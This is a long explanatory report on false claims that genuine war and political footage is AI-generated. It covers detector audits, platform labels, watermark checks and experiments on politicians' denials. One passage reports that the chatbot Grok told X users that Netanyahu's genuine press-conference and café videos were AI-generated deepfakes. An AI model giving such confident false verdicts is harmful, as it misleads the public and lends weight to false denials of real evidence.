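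404 Media, a technology news site, ran the photograph through AI or Not and got the same result. It then asked Hany Farid, a specialist in manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, to examine the file. Farid noted that the table leg and a screw were well formed, whereas AI generators of the time usually bent straight lines. The shadows of a man's fingers, a white sheet and what looked like a gurney were consistent with a single overhead light. Farid's own detection software classified the image as real, and so did four other tools that 404 Media tried.

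The Israeli post contained two more photographs, one of them showing the same body from another angle, and AI or Not classified both as real. Anyone who saw the screenshot could have tested the second view within a minute and gotten the opposite result for the same scene.

Farid's conclusion covered only the use of AI. He told 404 Media that he did not know what the photograph showed or when it was taken, and that a coroner would have to say what it was. The picture is therefore genuine in the sense that a camera took it, but Farid's analysis did not show whether the Israeli government's caption about the baby was true.

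The company behind AI or Not later changed its finding to "inconclusive", explaining that the image had been compressed and altered to hide identifying details. It no longer called the photograph AI-generated, but it did not say the photograph was real, although several specialists had by then concluded that AI was probably not involved. 404 Media also found that a tool on the model-sharing site Hugging Face rated a genuine New York Times photograph of a Palestinian journalist killed in Gaza as 52% likely to be artificial, a figure that either side of an argument could quote.

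In the same weeks, a Community Note on X, a short correction that ordinary users write and rate, wrongly labelled a graphic image from the war as AI-generated. The note then disappeared (Poynter, 2023).

#### The Netanyahu café video

The best-documented case began on March 9, 2026, in the second week of the war between Iran and a U.S.–Israeli alliance, when social media users claimed that Iranian missiles had killed the brother of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The rumour soon became that Netanyahu himself was dead, Tuquero (2026) reports in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. On March 11, Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting, and a video appeared on X of a man who looked like him lying on rubble. The video had signs of AI generation, including two rescue workers who seemed to melt together.

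Netanyahu gave a press conference by video on March 12. Social media users circulated a blurry still in which his right hand seemed to have six fingers. The fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes showed that he had five and that the bulge of his palm looked like a sixth. Chowdhury (2026) reports in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, a reconstruction for the Indian fact-checker BOOM, that Grok nevertheless told X users the footage was AI-generated and cited the six fingers.

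On March 15 Netanyahu posted a video from the Sataf café near Jerusalem in which he ordered coffee, joked about the rumours and held up both hands to show five fingers on each. Users put it through detectors the same day. Hive's detector rated the video "likely to be AI-Generated" with a probability of 96.9%, according to *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), written for the ratings company NewsGuard. The X account Sprinter Press restated this result as "96.9% created with AI and is not real", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'They Say I'm What?'*.

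That rewording dropped the word "likely" and turned the probability that AI made the video into the share of the video that AI had made. According to IBTimes UK's *Where Is Netanyahu?*, another user said the same day that the video was 78.9% likely to be AI-generated. Both figures circulated as evidence for the same conclusion, and the people who posted them did not seem concerned that they differed. Grok also called the video a deepfake.

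Other viewers objected that the coffee should have spilled, that a pocket seemed to jump, and that a screen on the counter showed the year as 2024. BOOM attributes most of these oddities to video compression, and a disappearing coffee stain to an ordinary cut between two shots.

The strongest evidence that the visit happened came from outside the video file. PolitiFact matched the beams and a pair of shelves in Netanyahu's video to those in a video that a design studio had published in September 2025. A forger could have copied a real interior, so the match alone proves only that the place exists. The café also posted its own pictures of Netanyahu there, which are stronger evidence because they came from another source. Two Northwestern University researchers, V.S. Subrahmanian and Marco Postiglione, read the date on the counter screen as 2026, which countered the claim that the footage was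 old.

The forensic findings were slightly less uniform. GetReal Security, a detection company that Farid co-founded, found no signs of AI in the sound or the pictures. Subrahmanian and Postiglione got mixed results when they analyzed Netanyahu's videos. BOOM sent the café video to WITNESS's response force, which passed it to three independent teams. The teams used tools that look for face swaps, mismatched lip movements and unnatural motion, and all three found no significant evidence of manipulation. Some tools flagged the pixels around the coffee cup, but the experts attributed this to the sharp contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket and concluded that the video was very likely authentic. BOOM published this on March 20, five days after the video appeared.

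Hive's error probably came from the blurred background. NewsGuard attributes the blur to a filter or light edit, and the WITNESS experts attribute it to a phone's portrait mode. Either way, the blur did not change the event shown. NewsGuard's later audit is consistent with this explanation: Hive passed all 15 untouched war photographs but flagged 27% of the same pictures after a light AI touch-up. Hive did not answer NewsGuard's questions.

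The score was also much weaker evidence than it looked, even if Hive's percentages are accurate for an equal mix of real and fake files. Someone who initially saw a 1% chance that a prime minister's office would post a fabricated video of him should have raised that to only about 24% after seeing the score. If the café's pictures were 50 times more likely to exist after a real visit than after a fake one, they would lower the chance to below 1%. Tal Hagin, an analyst who verifies AI-generated media, made a similar point to BOOM, saying that proving an official government account had posted an AI video takes "a completely different level of proof" from proving that a random TikTok clip is AI-generated.

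Netanyahu posted another video on March 16, outdoors and among other people. Viewers noticed that his ring vanished in some frames, and the footage was then labeled fake in a Community Note on X. On March 17 he appeared with Mike Huckabee, the U.S. ambassador, who said the president had sent him to make sure Netanyahu was okay. "Yes, I'm alive," Netanyahu answered. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between March 9 and March 17, according to PolitiFact.

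#### Invented forensic evidence

During the same war, other people fabricated technical evidence that real images were fake. The photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed victims after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on March 1, 2026, and international newspapers published the pictures. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted coloured "heatmaps" of the photographs, with outputs from Gemini and ChatGPT, and said the images were very likely AI-generated. For *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026) showed the heatmaps to specialists, one of whom, İlke Demir, believed the heatmaps were themselves AI-generated.

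Kouchari answered by posting the flat originals beside the edited versions that the newspapers had used. Even better evidence came from another photographer, Hamid Vakili, who had taken pictures at the same place seconds later from a different position.

On March 9, an X account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute used error level analysis to dismiss a genuine New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran as fake. Error level analysis looks for parts of an image that have been compressed differently. The account ran the test on a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons, so the result reflected the screenshot and could not show whether the photograph was genuine. The thread drew more than 600,000 views.

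The earlier worry that someone would alter a real picture to discredit it has also come true. In April 2024, unknown people used AI to add a third leg to a picture of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza, then circulated it as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims are AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot report that Hagin traced the original, but the altered copy kept circulating. Detection companies could not have prevented these episodes by wording their results better, because the people spreading the claims fabricated their evidence.

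### Experts who could not decide

In 2023 WITNESS's response force examined a leaked conversation between prominent Nigerian public figures. According to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, low quality, heavy compression and background music prevented the experts from determining with AI detection tools whether the recording was genuine. The inconclusive result protected the speakers if the recording was genuine and left them under suspicion if it was fake.

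Sound recordings are especially likely to end this way. They made up 64% of the force's cases, compared with 31% for video and 5% for images. A recorded phone call has no beams or shelves to compare with an earlier film of the room, and usually no bystander recorded it too. The speakers are best placed to confirm it, but they may have the most to lose by doing so.

Detection tools sometimes fail because of their own limits. In Cambodia, a leaked clip seemed to capture a former prime minister ordering an assassination, and anlen reports that some tools could not process it because they did not support Khmer. Reporting only "inconclusive" would have suggested doubt about the recording when the problem was in the software.

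In Mexico, a widely shared image appeared to show President Andrés Manuel López Obrador posing with the drug trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. People ran two versions through public detectors, one they suspected was the original and one they suspected had been altered, and the tools gave conflicting results. According to both anlen and the WITNESS overview, this worsened public confusion and mistrust.

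More advanced tools resolved the question with high confidence, but neither account reports which version was authentic or whether the two men ever posed together. Readers learn that the detectors disagreed but not what the answer was, which helps anyone who wants the public to believe that nobody can know.

Analysts can sometimes reach a conclusion even when detectors disagree. Pro-Russian accounts spread a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier and claimed he was giving a Nazi salute. The force's detectors disagreed about whether AI had altered the picture, so the analysts looked at related accounts, searched for images in a similar style and used other kinds of image analysis until they reached a conclusion. The Associated Press fact-check that WITNESS cites describes a soldier balancing on his prosthetic limbs. The false part was the caption. The force's experts went beyond AI detection in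 a third of all their cases.

People who distrust a video's caption may also wrongly conclude that the video is AI-generated. In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians queuing and cheering at an aid site in Rafah run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a U.S.- and Israeli-backed group. Social media users called it AI-generated, but Farid found no signs of that. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the footage was real but the message that Palestinians welcomed the foundation was false. The doubters had reason to distrust the publisher, but they were wrong to call the video AI-generated.

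### Macron's remarks on the October 2026 riots

Politicians can also cast doubt on recordings without mentioning any. Protests over living costs in France turned into rioting and looting in Paris and other cities on October 17, 2026. Donald Trump blamed Muslim migrants without evidence. In Qatar on October 21, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of exploiting the unrest (*Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026).

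Macron said that people had seen "AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France". He then said it was "completely false" that hordes of migrants and Islamists had invaded the country, a claim about people, not images. He added that some foreign leaders "sometimes naively repeat AI-generated content". He did not name any recording or call the riots or looting fake. The Associated Press noted that he did not specify which images he meant or explain how he knew the content was false.

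Some images of the riots were fake. Two days earlier, Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) had identified one by its SynthID watermark and several visual glitches. On the day Macron spoke, Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) identified a picture of two old people in their underwear as AI-generated. Summers later reported for the Australian news agency AAP, in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, that this image also carried a SynthID watermark. Lee and Summers found in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online* that other misleading posts used old footage from elsewhere.

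Real footage of the violence was circulating at the same time. The commentary *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) cites Le Monde's description of livestreamed violence and looting alongside images alleged to be AI-generated. Macron's statement about AI images was therefore accurate. But because he didn't say which images he meant, anyone who didn't want to believe a particular looting video could take his words to cover it.

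He could have avoided most of that by identifying the picture outside the Eiffel Tower, which Full Fact had already checked. Popular AI proposes that officials who allege fakery should identify the clip, give a method that others can repeat and correct their mistakes. The recommendation is untested, but following it would add only one sentence to a president's statement.

Identifying a specific image as fake may not stop it from casting doubt on genuine evidence. In April 2026 the pro-Israel commentator Eyal Yakoby posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets as evidence of the Iranian state's killing of protesters that January. Fact-checkers identified that particular image as fake. Alimardani and Rigot argue that it still helped the Iranian government suggest that all documentation of the killings was suspect, though they cite no official who used it that way. Genuine evidence was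 limited and easy to doubt. WITNESS had received photographs from Shiraz that showed only blood on the pavement, because the people taking them feared being seen if they raised their phones.

### What the cases cannot show

These cases can't be used to estimate how common false denials are, since most are known because somebody exposed the denial. A false denial that everyone believed would be recorded as a successful debunking of a fake, or not recorded at all. The known cases therefore lean towards denials that were easy to refute because the event was public, a second camera was running or a participant was willing to talk. WITNESS's figure of one third has a different bias, since it covers only recordings that people thought worth sending to experts.

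During the 2023 war in Gaza, Poynter reported that the vast majority of the images and videos that fact-checkers had debunked were real footage from another place or time. The New York Times reported that researchers had found relatively few AI fakes, and that people paid far more attention to footage that was suspected of being AI-generated but showed no signs of it. Neither report counted how often people dismissed genuine footage as fake. Both also predate the 2026 Iran war, in which, according to Alimardani and Rigot, journalists and fact-checkers considered the amount of AI-generated material unprecedented. As fakes become more common, honest accusations of fakery are more likely to be right, but false ones are also easier to believe, so the 2023 proportions are a poor guide to the present.

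Large audiences are not evidence of changed opinions either. The 21 million views of the AI or Not screenshot include views by people who laughed at it, already distrusted Israel, or scrolled past. The Netanyahu rumour began six days before Hive's score existed, so the score could not have started it. The score may have persuaded some undecided people, or it may only have given believers something new to post. Hagin's impression was that people began with a conclusion and looked for anything that fitted it.

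Comments are no better as a measure. The Whistler reported that Nigerians largely mocked Senator Oshiomhole's explanation. Dubawa found commenters divided between his supporters and his opponents. One supporter blamed "opposition elements", the rallying response that Schiff and colleagues described. People who comment on a scandal are not a representative sample of voters, and nobody had asked them beforehand what they thought of the senator.

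Court cases can show whether a denial persuaded a judge, who has to give reasons for a decision. Judge Pennypacker rejected Tesla's argument, and an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2023) found that courts had so far not accepted claims of deepfaked evidence. Voters don't have to explain their decisions, so to find out whether a denial changes their minds, researchers have to show the same scandal to similar groups of people, with and without the denial, and compare their answers.

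## Tests of public detection tools and the wording of their results

People in such disputes usually quote scores from public websites, and few of them know how often those websites are wrong. After Hive wrongly flagged the Netanyahu video, NewsGuard tested five of these websites on photographs from the same war.

### Five detectors on photographs of the Iran war

For their May 2026 audit, Blachez and colleagues took 15 authentic images from sources such as Reuters, The New York Times and Google Earth. They used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to make a lightly edited and a heavily edited version of each. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background. The heavy edit changed what the picture showed, for instance by adding smoke over a nuclear facility to make it look destroyed. They ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest version of each detector. The table gives the number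 of images, out of 15, that each detector flagged as AI-generated.

| Detector | Authentic photographs | Light edits | Heavy edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | unclear |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The audit gives two figures for Hive's result on heavy edits that don't match, nine of 15 and 73.33%, so that result is unclear. Ten of the 75 checks on authentic photographs (13.33%) were false alarms. The false-alarm rate was 40% for ScamAI, 20% for ZeroGPT and 6.67% for AI or Not.

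The detectors returned percentages, and the auditors treated 50% or more as AI-generated and 49% or less as real. A score of 51% therefore counted the same as one of 99%, and no result could be inconclusive. Many members of the public probably read scores this way, but a careful user might set the threshold higher. The published rates don't show whether ScamAI's six false alarms scored just above 50% or close to 100%. A higher threshold would have removed them only in the first case.

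Fifteen photographs are also too few to show that a detector rarely flags authentic ones. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of such photographs would still pass all 15 about one time in five (0.9^15 ≈ 0.21), and one that wrongly flags 20% would do so about 3.5% of the time. Hive and Sightengine flagged none of the 15, but their true false-alarm rates could still be as high as about a fifth. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them and ScamAI, which flagged six, because two detectors with the same true rate would produce a split as uneven as 6 to 0 less than 2% of the time. ZeroGPT flagged three, and a 3 to 0 split would occur about 22% of the time, so the audit cannot show that Hive is better than ZeroGPT on authentic photographs.

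The companies advertise much better figures. ScamAI's website lists 95.3% detection accuracy, with a note that accuracy varies by type of media, and AI or Not's website lists 98.9%. AI or Not's one false alarm in 15 is consistent with its advertised figure, but ScamAI's six in 15 would be almost impossible if it were wrong about only 5% of authentic photographs like these.

ScamAI's co-founder told the auditors that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image. ZeroGPT's chief executive blamed false alarms on resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, and said that news images from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. If they are right, false alarms are most common on the pictures that a government or army has most reason to deny. The photographs in the audit came mainly from professional outlets, so clips that witnesses film on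 phones and forward through messaging apps may produce even more false alarms.

Checkers usually want to know whether AI changed what a picture shows, but most of these detectors flagged light edits about as often as heavy ones. ScamAI flagged 12 heavy edits and 14 light ones, so its flag was slightly more likely after a harmless touch-up than after a fabrication. For the other three detectors with usable figures, a flag was 1.15 to 1.25 times as likely on a heavy edit as on a light one. When a checker already knows that AI altered a photograph, these flags give almost no information about whether the alteration mattered.

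Part of the reason is that the companies define "AI-generated" differently. ScamAI's co-founder said his company would classify a real image with an AI filter as AI-manipulated. Sightengine's founder said its base model is meant to flag images that AI fully generated or heavily edited, and that the company has more advanced models for lighter edits. By that definition, Sightengine correctly passed most of the light edits, but it also passed ten of the 15 heavy ones.

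The five detectors disagreed on 35 of the 45 images. Hive and Sightengine flagged none of the authentic photographs, and the other three raised ten false alarms in total, so at most ten of the 35 were authentic. The detectors therefore disagreed on at least 25 of the 30 edited images. Some of those disagreements come from the detectors' different definitions and some from missed edits, and a user looking at five results cannot tell which.

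When detectors disagree, people can also easily choose one that gives the result they want. ScamAI alone flagged 14 of the 15 lightly edited photographs, so someone who wanted to call one of them fake could nearly always have found a detector to support the claim. They could have done the same for at least six of the 15 untouched photographs.

### Six free tools tested by investigators

*How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of free tool. Two investigators with law enforcement experience ran the tests. DecopyAI, FaceOnLive and Bitmind are detectors that return "real" or "fake" with a percentage. FotoForensics, Forensically and InVID & WeVerify are forensic programs that produce maps of features such as compression and noise, and the user has to decide whether the patterns indicate tampering.

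The detectors correctly classified 92% or 93% of 60 genuine images but only 48% to 70% of 90 fakes. On a separate set of 100 images, the investigators using forensic programs caught 83% to 87% of the fakes, but they correctly classified only 70% of genuine images with Forensically, 57% with FotoForensics and 38% with InVID & WeVerify. The likelihood ratio was between about 6 and 9 for a flag from a detector, and between 1.4 and 2.8 for a suspicious reading from a forensic program. If a picture has a 50% chance of being fake, a suspicious reading from InVID & WeVerify raises that to about 58%.

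InVID & WeVerify runs many tests on each image, and according to its documentation, users should look for agreement among several of them. A user who follows this advice can still be misled. On one genuine photograph, several tests flagged the same area because a strongly coloured object stood against a contrasting background. Since all of them had reacted to the same harmless feature, their agreement was little evidence of manipulation.

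None of the three detectors caught any of the ten fakes made with HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars. Rettinger and colleagues also found that a detector's confidence could stay high when it was wrong about a fake. Bitmind, like Neural Defend, reports confidence in its verdict, whether "real" or "fake", so the researchers had to invert its scores for images it labeled "real" to compare the three detectors.

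An investigator who examined the same 150 images as the detectors, using only zoom, classified 94% of them correctly. The investigator passed 93% of the genuine images, no better than the detectors. The whole advantage over the detectors came from catching 94% of the fakes, often by noticing faults in eyes, mouths and objects. Many of the fakes came from older generators such as StyleGAN3 and Midjourney 6, so a trained investigator would probably do worse on current images.

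### Labels on social media platforms

Most people never run a detector, and if they learn that a recording involves AI, it is usually from a label on the post. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) checked how reliably Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube apply such labels. In August 2026 they collected 10,722 posts and examined 500 by hand, including 400 they had found with search words such as "war", "explosion" and "police". They judged 43 of the 400 to be deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated content that a viewer could take for genuine. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) carried a platform's AI label. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

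The researchers also uploaded 17 files they had made with ten AI tools and waited 24 hours. Instagram labelled 14 of the 17, TikTok ten and X seven, while YouTube labelled five of the eight videos it could accept. In total, the platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%), even though 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable signs of AI generation. TikTok lists Content Credentials among the signals it checks, but it labelled neither of the two OpenAI files that carried them.

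Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an earlier upload test for the publication Indicator, which found rates of 14% on Instagram, about a third on TikTok and roughly half on YouTube. The two tests used different files, but the platforms seem to have improved.

A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a recording is genuine. If platforms label a third of deepfakes and never label genuine posts, a missing label lowers a 10% chance that a post is a deepfake only to about 7%. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) also concludes from this audit that a missing label does not show that a post is free of AI.

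The audit measured misses much better than false alarms. Every file in the upload test was AI-made, so the test cannot show how often a platform labels an ordinary photograph as AI. Among the 500 posts, five carried an AI label although the annotators had found no clear sign of generation. Those five could be very good fakes, photographs with small AI edits, or false alarms. The false-alarm rate, which matters more to a person trying to prove that a recording is real, remains unknown.

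YouTube guards against such errors by letting creators remove labels that its own detection system triggered. They cannot remove labels based on more reliable signals. This distinction makes sense for honest creators, but a dishonest one can also remove a correct label.

The platforms also remove evidence that others could use. When the researchers downloaded the files they had uploaded, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers can read.

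### What the labels tell a viewer

The same audit records the wording that each platform was using in August 2026.

| Platform | Label on the post | Further information |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | "AI info" or "AI creator" | Meaning and source of the label; some posts have only "Likely made with AI" in the description |
| TikTok | "Creator labeled as AI-generated" or "Contains AI-generated media" | Meaning, on mobile only; sometimes "AI-generated" or "AI-modified" |
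| X | "Made with AI" or "Made with Grok Imagine" | None |
| YouTube | "AI" | "Made with AI", sometimes with the company that supplied the signal |

TikTok's labels are the most informative, because they show whether the creator or the platform applied them. "Contains" is also careful wording, since it means only that some AI material is present. "Made with AI" is the least careful wording, because most people who saw it on a genuine photograph with one retouched corner would think AI had generated the whole scene.

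Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, began labelling posts "Made with AI" in May 2024 and dropped the wording within three months. A misleading video of President Biden, edited without AI, had led to the label. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the video broke no rule and recommended labelling misleading altered media instead of removing it. Meta applied the label based on creators' disclosures and industry-standard signals in the files.

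Photographers soon complained about Meta's label for AI-generated images. Tests by the photography site PetaPixel showed that using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger the label, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*. In Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta acknowledged that it was flagging content with only minor AI edits.

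In July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info". PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) pointed out that the same images still received the label, so Meta had replaced a false statement with a vaguer one. "AI info" gives almost no information about a picture, so it can hardly be wrong, but viewers have to tap it to learn more.

Very few viewers act on the label. In 29 days of October 2024, Facebook displayed it more than 380 billion times, and Meta counted about 26 million actions on it, such as clicks, or roughly one for every 15,000 displays. Instagram's rate was even lower, with 60 million actions on over a trillion displays. Many displays must have gone unnoticed, so the rate among people who saw the label is higher. But if a label's meaning is explained only on a second page, most viewers will see just its two words.

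Meta has since gone further and, according to its current help page, does not label posts with signals of AI modification. Users can find the information under the post's options instead. This keeps a photographer who used AI to remove a speck from looking like a forger. But because the signal records only that AI modified the picture, not whether the change was material, it also hides the notice on a real photograph to which somebody has added a missile, unless the creator discloses the edit.

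Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan's *Implied Authenticity Effect?* describes Chinese rules from September 2025 that require both a visible label and a metadata label on all AI-generated text, images, sound and video. The rules penalise people who remove labels and, unusually, people who label human-made content as AI-generated. The second penalty is directly relevant to false denials because it treats a false alarm as a wrong in itself. By contrast, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that neither the EU's Digital Services Act, the main law on large platforms, nor its public guidance explains how platforms should handle the risk of mislabelling.

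The Chinese rules also reportedly ask platforms to separate confirmed, possible and suspected AI content. These grades would let a platform state a firm finding clearly without presenting a detector's guess as equally certain. But "possible" and "suspected" are hard to tell apart in ordinary speech, and a "suspected" label on a genuine recording would give the person in it something official to cite when denying that it is real.

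### How fact-checkers pass scores on

Detector companies mostly report results as a percentage, often with the word "likely", as Hive did for the Netanyahu video. They seldom put their error rates next to the result, and their advertising encourages confidence. CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) quotes Hive's slogan, "They said it couldn't be solved. We solved it." LeeYouk built a prototype social feed designed to show viewers the detector's accuracy, error rates, test conditions and known failures. In a study with 15 viewers, participants still questioned the detection's reliability, which may be the right reaction when a weak tool is described honestly.

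Fact-checkers tend to repeat a detection tool's percentage unchanged. Lead Stories put both scores for the Susan Dell video in its opening paragraph, as "87.5% likely AI-generated" and "as high as 99% likely". It explained further down that Sightengine's reading started at 4% before it rose. A second reading, for face manipulation, stayed below 30% for most of the clip and jumped to 96% at one point when the face was visible. Someone could have posted a screenshot of the first second as evidence that the video was real.

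The article reports this range, but its first paragraph gives only the maximum. This did no harm because the verdict did not depend on the scores. Lead Stories put the Instagram AI notices before the scores, and one notice named the video model that made the clip. The finding would have survived if Hive had later changed its result to 30%, but an article that led with the 87.5% would have looked refuted.

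Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) puts its best evidence first. The verdict cites a SynthID watermark that OpenAI's public checker, Verify, found in the video's thumbnail, and Hive's 92.7% score appears only in the body.

The article also states that the watermark entered the video when somebody made it with OpenAI tools, but the evidence for that is weaker. OpenAI's help page lists SynthID for images and audio but no signal for video. Somebody may have generated a still image with OpenAI and animated it with another company's program. The bear rescue is still almost certainly AI-made, but a forger or an OpenAI critic could dispute the detail about the tool. A fact-check that claimed only "OpenAI's watermark is in the thumbnail" would have given them nothing to dispute.

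Full Fact's *Cost of living protest video is AI generated* examined a clip of a supposed British protest and a man complaining about bills and immigration. The verdict begins "The video is fake" and gives several independent reasons, without a percentage. It cites a SynthID watermark in both the sound and the picture, visual glitches, and streets that do not match the geography of London. The watermark shows only that AI tools were involved, while the mismatched streets show that the scene was invented.

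### Why a found watermark and a missing one differ

A watermark checker looks for one exact pattern. A genuine photograph that never passed through the generator should match it only by rare chance, so finding the watermark has a very high likelihood ratio.

Suppose that 30% of the fakes in circulation carry a readable watermark from a particular company, and that the checker wrongly finds it in one genuine file in 1,000. A match is then 300 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine file. If a file had a 10% chance of being fake before the check, a match raises that chance to 97%. The checker finds no watermark in 70% of fakes and 99.9% of genuine files, a ratio of 0.70, so finding no watermark lowers the 10% only to about 7%. This is weak evidence however good the checker is, because most of the fakes carry no readable watermark.

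Checkers also miss watermarks that are present. OpenAI has published detection rates for textGrain, its watermark for text. When set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake, the checker found the watermark in 69% of watermarked Spanish samples and 42% of watermarked Romanian ones. OpenAI later strengthened the signal for languages where detection was weaker.

A detected watermark supports only one firm conclusion, that a particular company's tool processed the file. OpenAI has gradually moved towards that wording. When it launched Verify in May 2026, it described the tool as a way to learn whether its products had generated an image. By August, an OpenAI help page described matching content as "generated by, or exported from, OpenAI tools". The November version describes it as "likely processed by an OpenAI tool" and adds that the signal does not show how much of the content the tool generated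 or edited.

The November wording, "processed by", is the safest against false denials. If somebody used ChatGPT to change a trivial detail of a genuine photograph, a report that the file was "generated by OpenAI" is false. "Processed by" is still true, although a denier can use it to mislead readers who don't notice the difference. A fact-checker can prevent that by stating what the tool seems to have changed.

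OpenAI's developer interface reports Content Credentials and the SynthID watermark separately instead of giving a single verdict. The documentation's example shows credentials "detected" and the watermark "not detected" for the same image. Both results are correct, but quoting only the second would mislead readers, so a fact-checker who publishes a screenshot should include the whole result.

Google reports its findings separately for different parts of a file. Its announcement of video checks in the Gemini app included an example answer in which the app found the SynthID watermark in ten seconds of the audio but not in the picture. A checker could use that answer to report that AI made or altered some of the audio without suggesting that the footage was false. Google's help page also has a category for unclear results, which can occur, for example, when an image is too simple to hold a watermark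 or an edit is too small to leave a detectable one.

Google delivers SynthID results through its Gemini chatbot, which introduces errors of its own. Lead Stories (2026) reported in July that Gemini's SynthID check could confuse results within the same chat, so a cautious fact-checker would test each file in a new one. It is also uncertain whose watermarks the app can read. According to Google's help page, the check covers only content from Google's own AI tools, yet in September Rijsbosch and colleagues got a SynthID match through Gemini for an image made with ChatGPT. A report of "no SynthID found" therefore means little unless it names the tool and the date of the check.

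## Experiments on false denials of genuine evidence

How much a checker's wording matters depends partly on how well false denials work. Researchers have measured this in randomised experiments, where the denial came from the politician concerned or from a supposed fact-checker. Denials of written reports clearly helped the politician, but the results for video conflict.

### Denials of written reports

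Schiff and colleagues ran the largest tests, five online experiments in 2021 and 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, said something insensitive or embarrassing. The researchers chose politicians who were neither in office nor running for it, to avoid influencing anyone's vote.

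In four of the five experiments, some participants then saw no reply from the politician. Others saw a statement, written by the researchers, that dismissed the story as misinformation. One version appealed to informational uncertainty and another to oppositional rallying. Everyone then rated how far they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

Both kinds of denial raised support for the politician after a written report. Across the four experiments, the uncertainty statement raised it by 0.17 standard deviations and the rallying statement by 0.21. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average participant above about 58% of the others. In the first experiment, about 44% of participants who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a denial.

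That is a large effect for one short statement, though the setting favoured the politician in some ways. The denial came straight after the scandal, and the researchers had removed most signs of which news outlet reported the story, so participants could not weigh the denial against the outlet's reputation. The setting may also have understated the effect, because participants saw one denial from a half-forgotten politician, whereas a sitting president can repeat a denial for weeks with help from friendly media.

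Both statements raised support for the politician across party lines, which the researchers had not expected. Rallying raised it by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing party. A denial typically moved opponents from strongly rejecting the politician to rejecting them less strongly, and moved members of the politician's party from neutral to supportive. Only the shift among the politician's own party seems likely to win many votes.

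### What people believed afterwards

A politician can gain support without convincing anyone that the story is false. Three of the experiments with a silent comparison group found no clear change in whether participants believed "the story about the politician". That phrase is ambiguous because participants who accepted the denial might have thought it meant the politician's version.

In November 2022 the researchers asked instead whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. Without a denial, 44% of participants believed the politician had, compared with 36% after the uncertainty statement and 35% after the rallying statement. Each denial therefore reduced the share who believed the true report by roughly a fifth, and more people gave the neutral answer in the middle of the scale.

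The 44% is low, since most people did not firmly accept a true written report even before anyone disputed it. Surprisingly, rallying reduced belief as much as the appeal to uncertainty did, so it does more than give supporters an excuse. Evidence that the politician really said the words might therefore weaken both kinds of denial.

Politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes existed, so some of this gain may have nothing to do with fakes. In October 2021 Schiff and colleagues compared the uncertainty statement with an apology and with a flat denial that did not mention misinformation. The uncertainty statement produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology and about 0.06 more than the flat denial. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the second one about 17% of the time. The five experiments are good evidence that denying a written report increases a politician's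 support, but weak evidence that blaming misinformation increases it more than a flat denial does. The researchers suggest that flat denials may work better now because audiences already know about fakes, but they could not test this.

A single denial did not measurably reduce trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was already low, with 23% to 33% of participants in the comparison groups saying they trusted the media.

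### Denials of video

Two of the American experiments, in February 2021 and November 2022, showed some participants a video of the politician's remark and others a transcript. Among those who saw the video, the uncertainty statement did not raise support for the politician in either year. The rallying statement had no effect in 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in 2022. Schiff and colleagues find these results somewhat reassuring and see them as a reason to use video evidence against politicians where it exists.

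The result is less reassuring for someone framed by a deepfake. Participants could not tell that the denials were lies, so a politician who truthfully called a video a deepfake would presumably have gained just as little.

The medium may not fully explain the difference between text and video. After a transcript, the politician said that the story was untrue. After a video, the politician said that it was a deepfake, which people could believe only if they thought someone had made the effort to forge it. The 2021 experiment also split 2,503 people among six groups, so each comparison has a margin of error of about 0.14, and the experiment could have missed a small gain.

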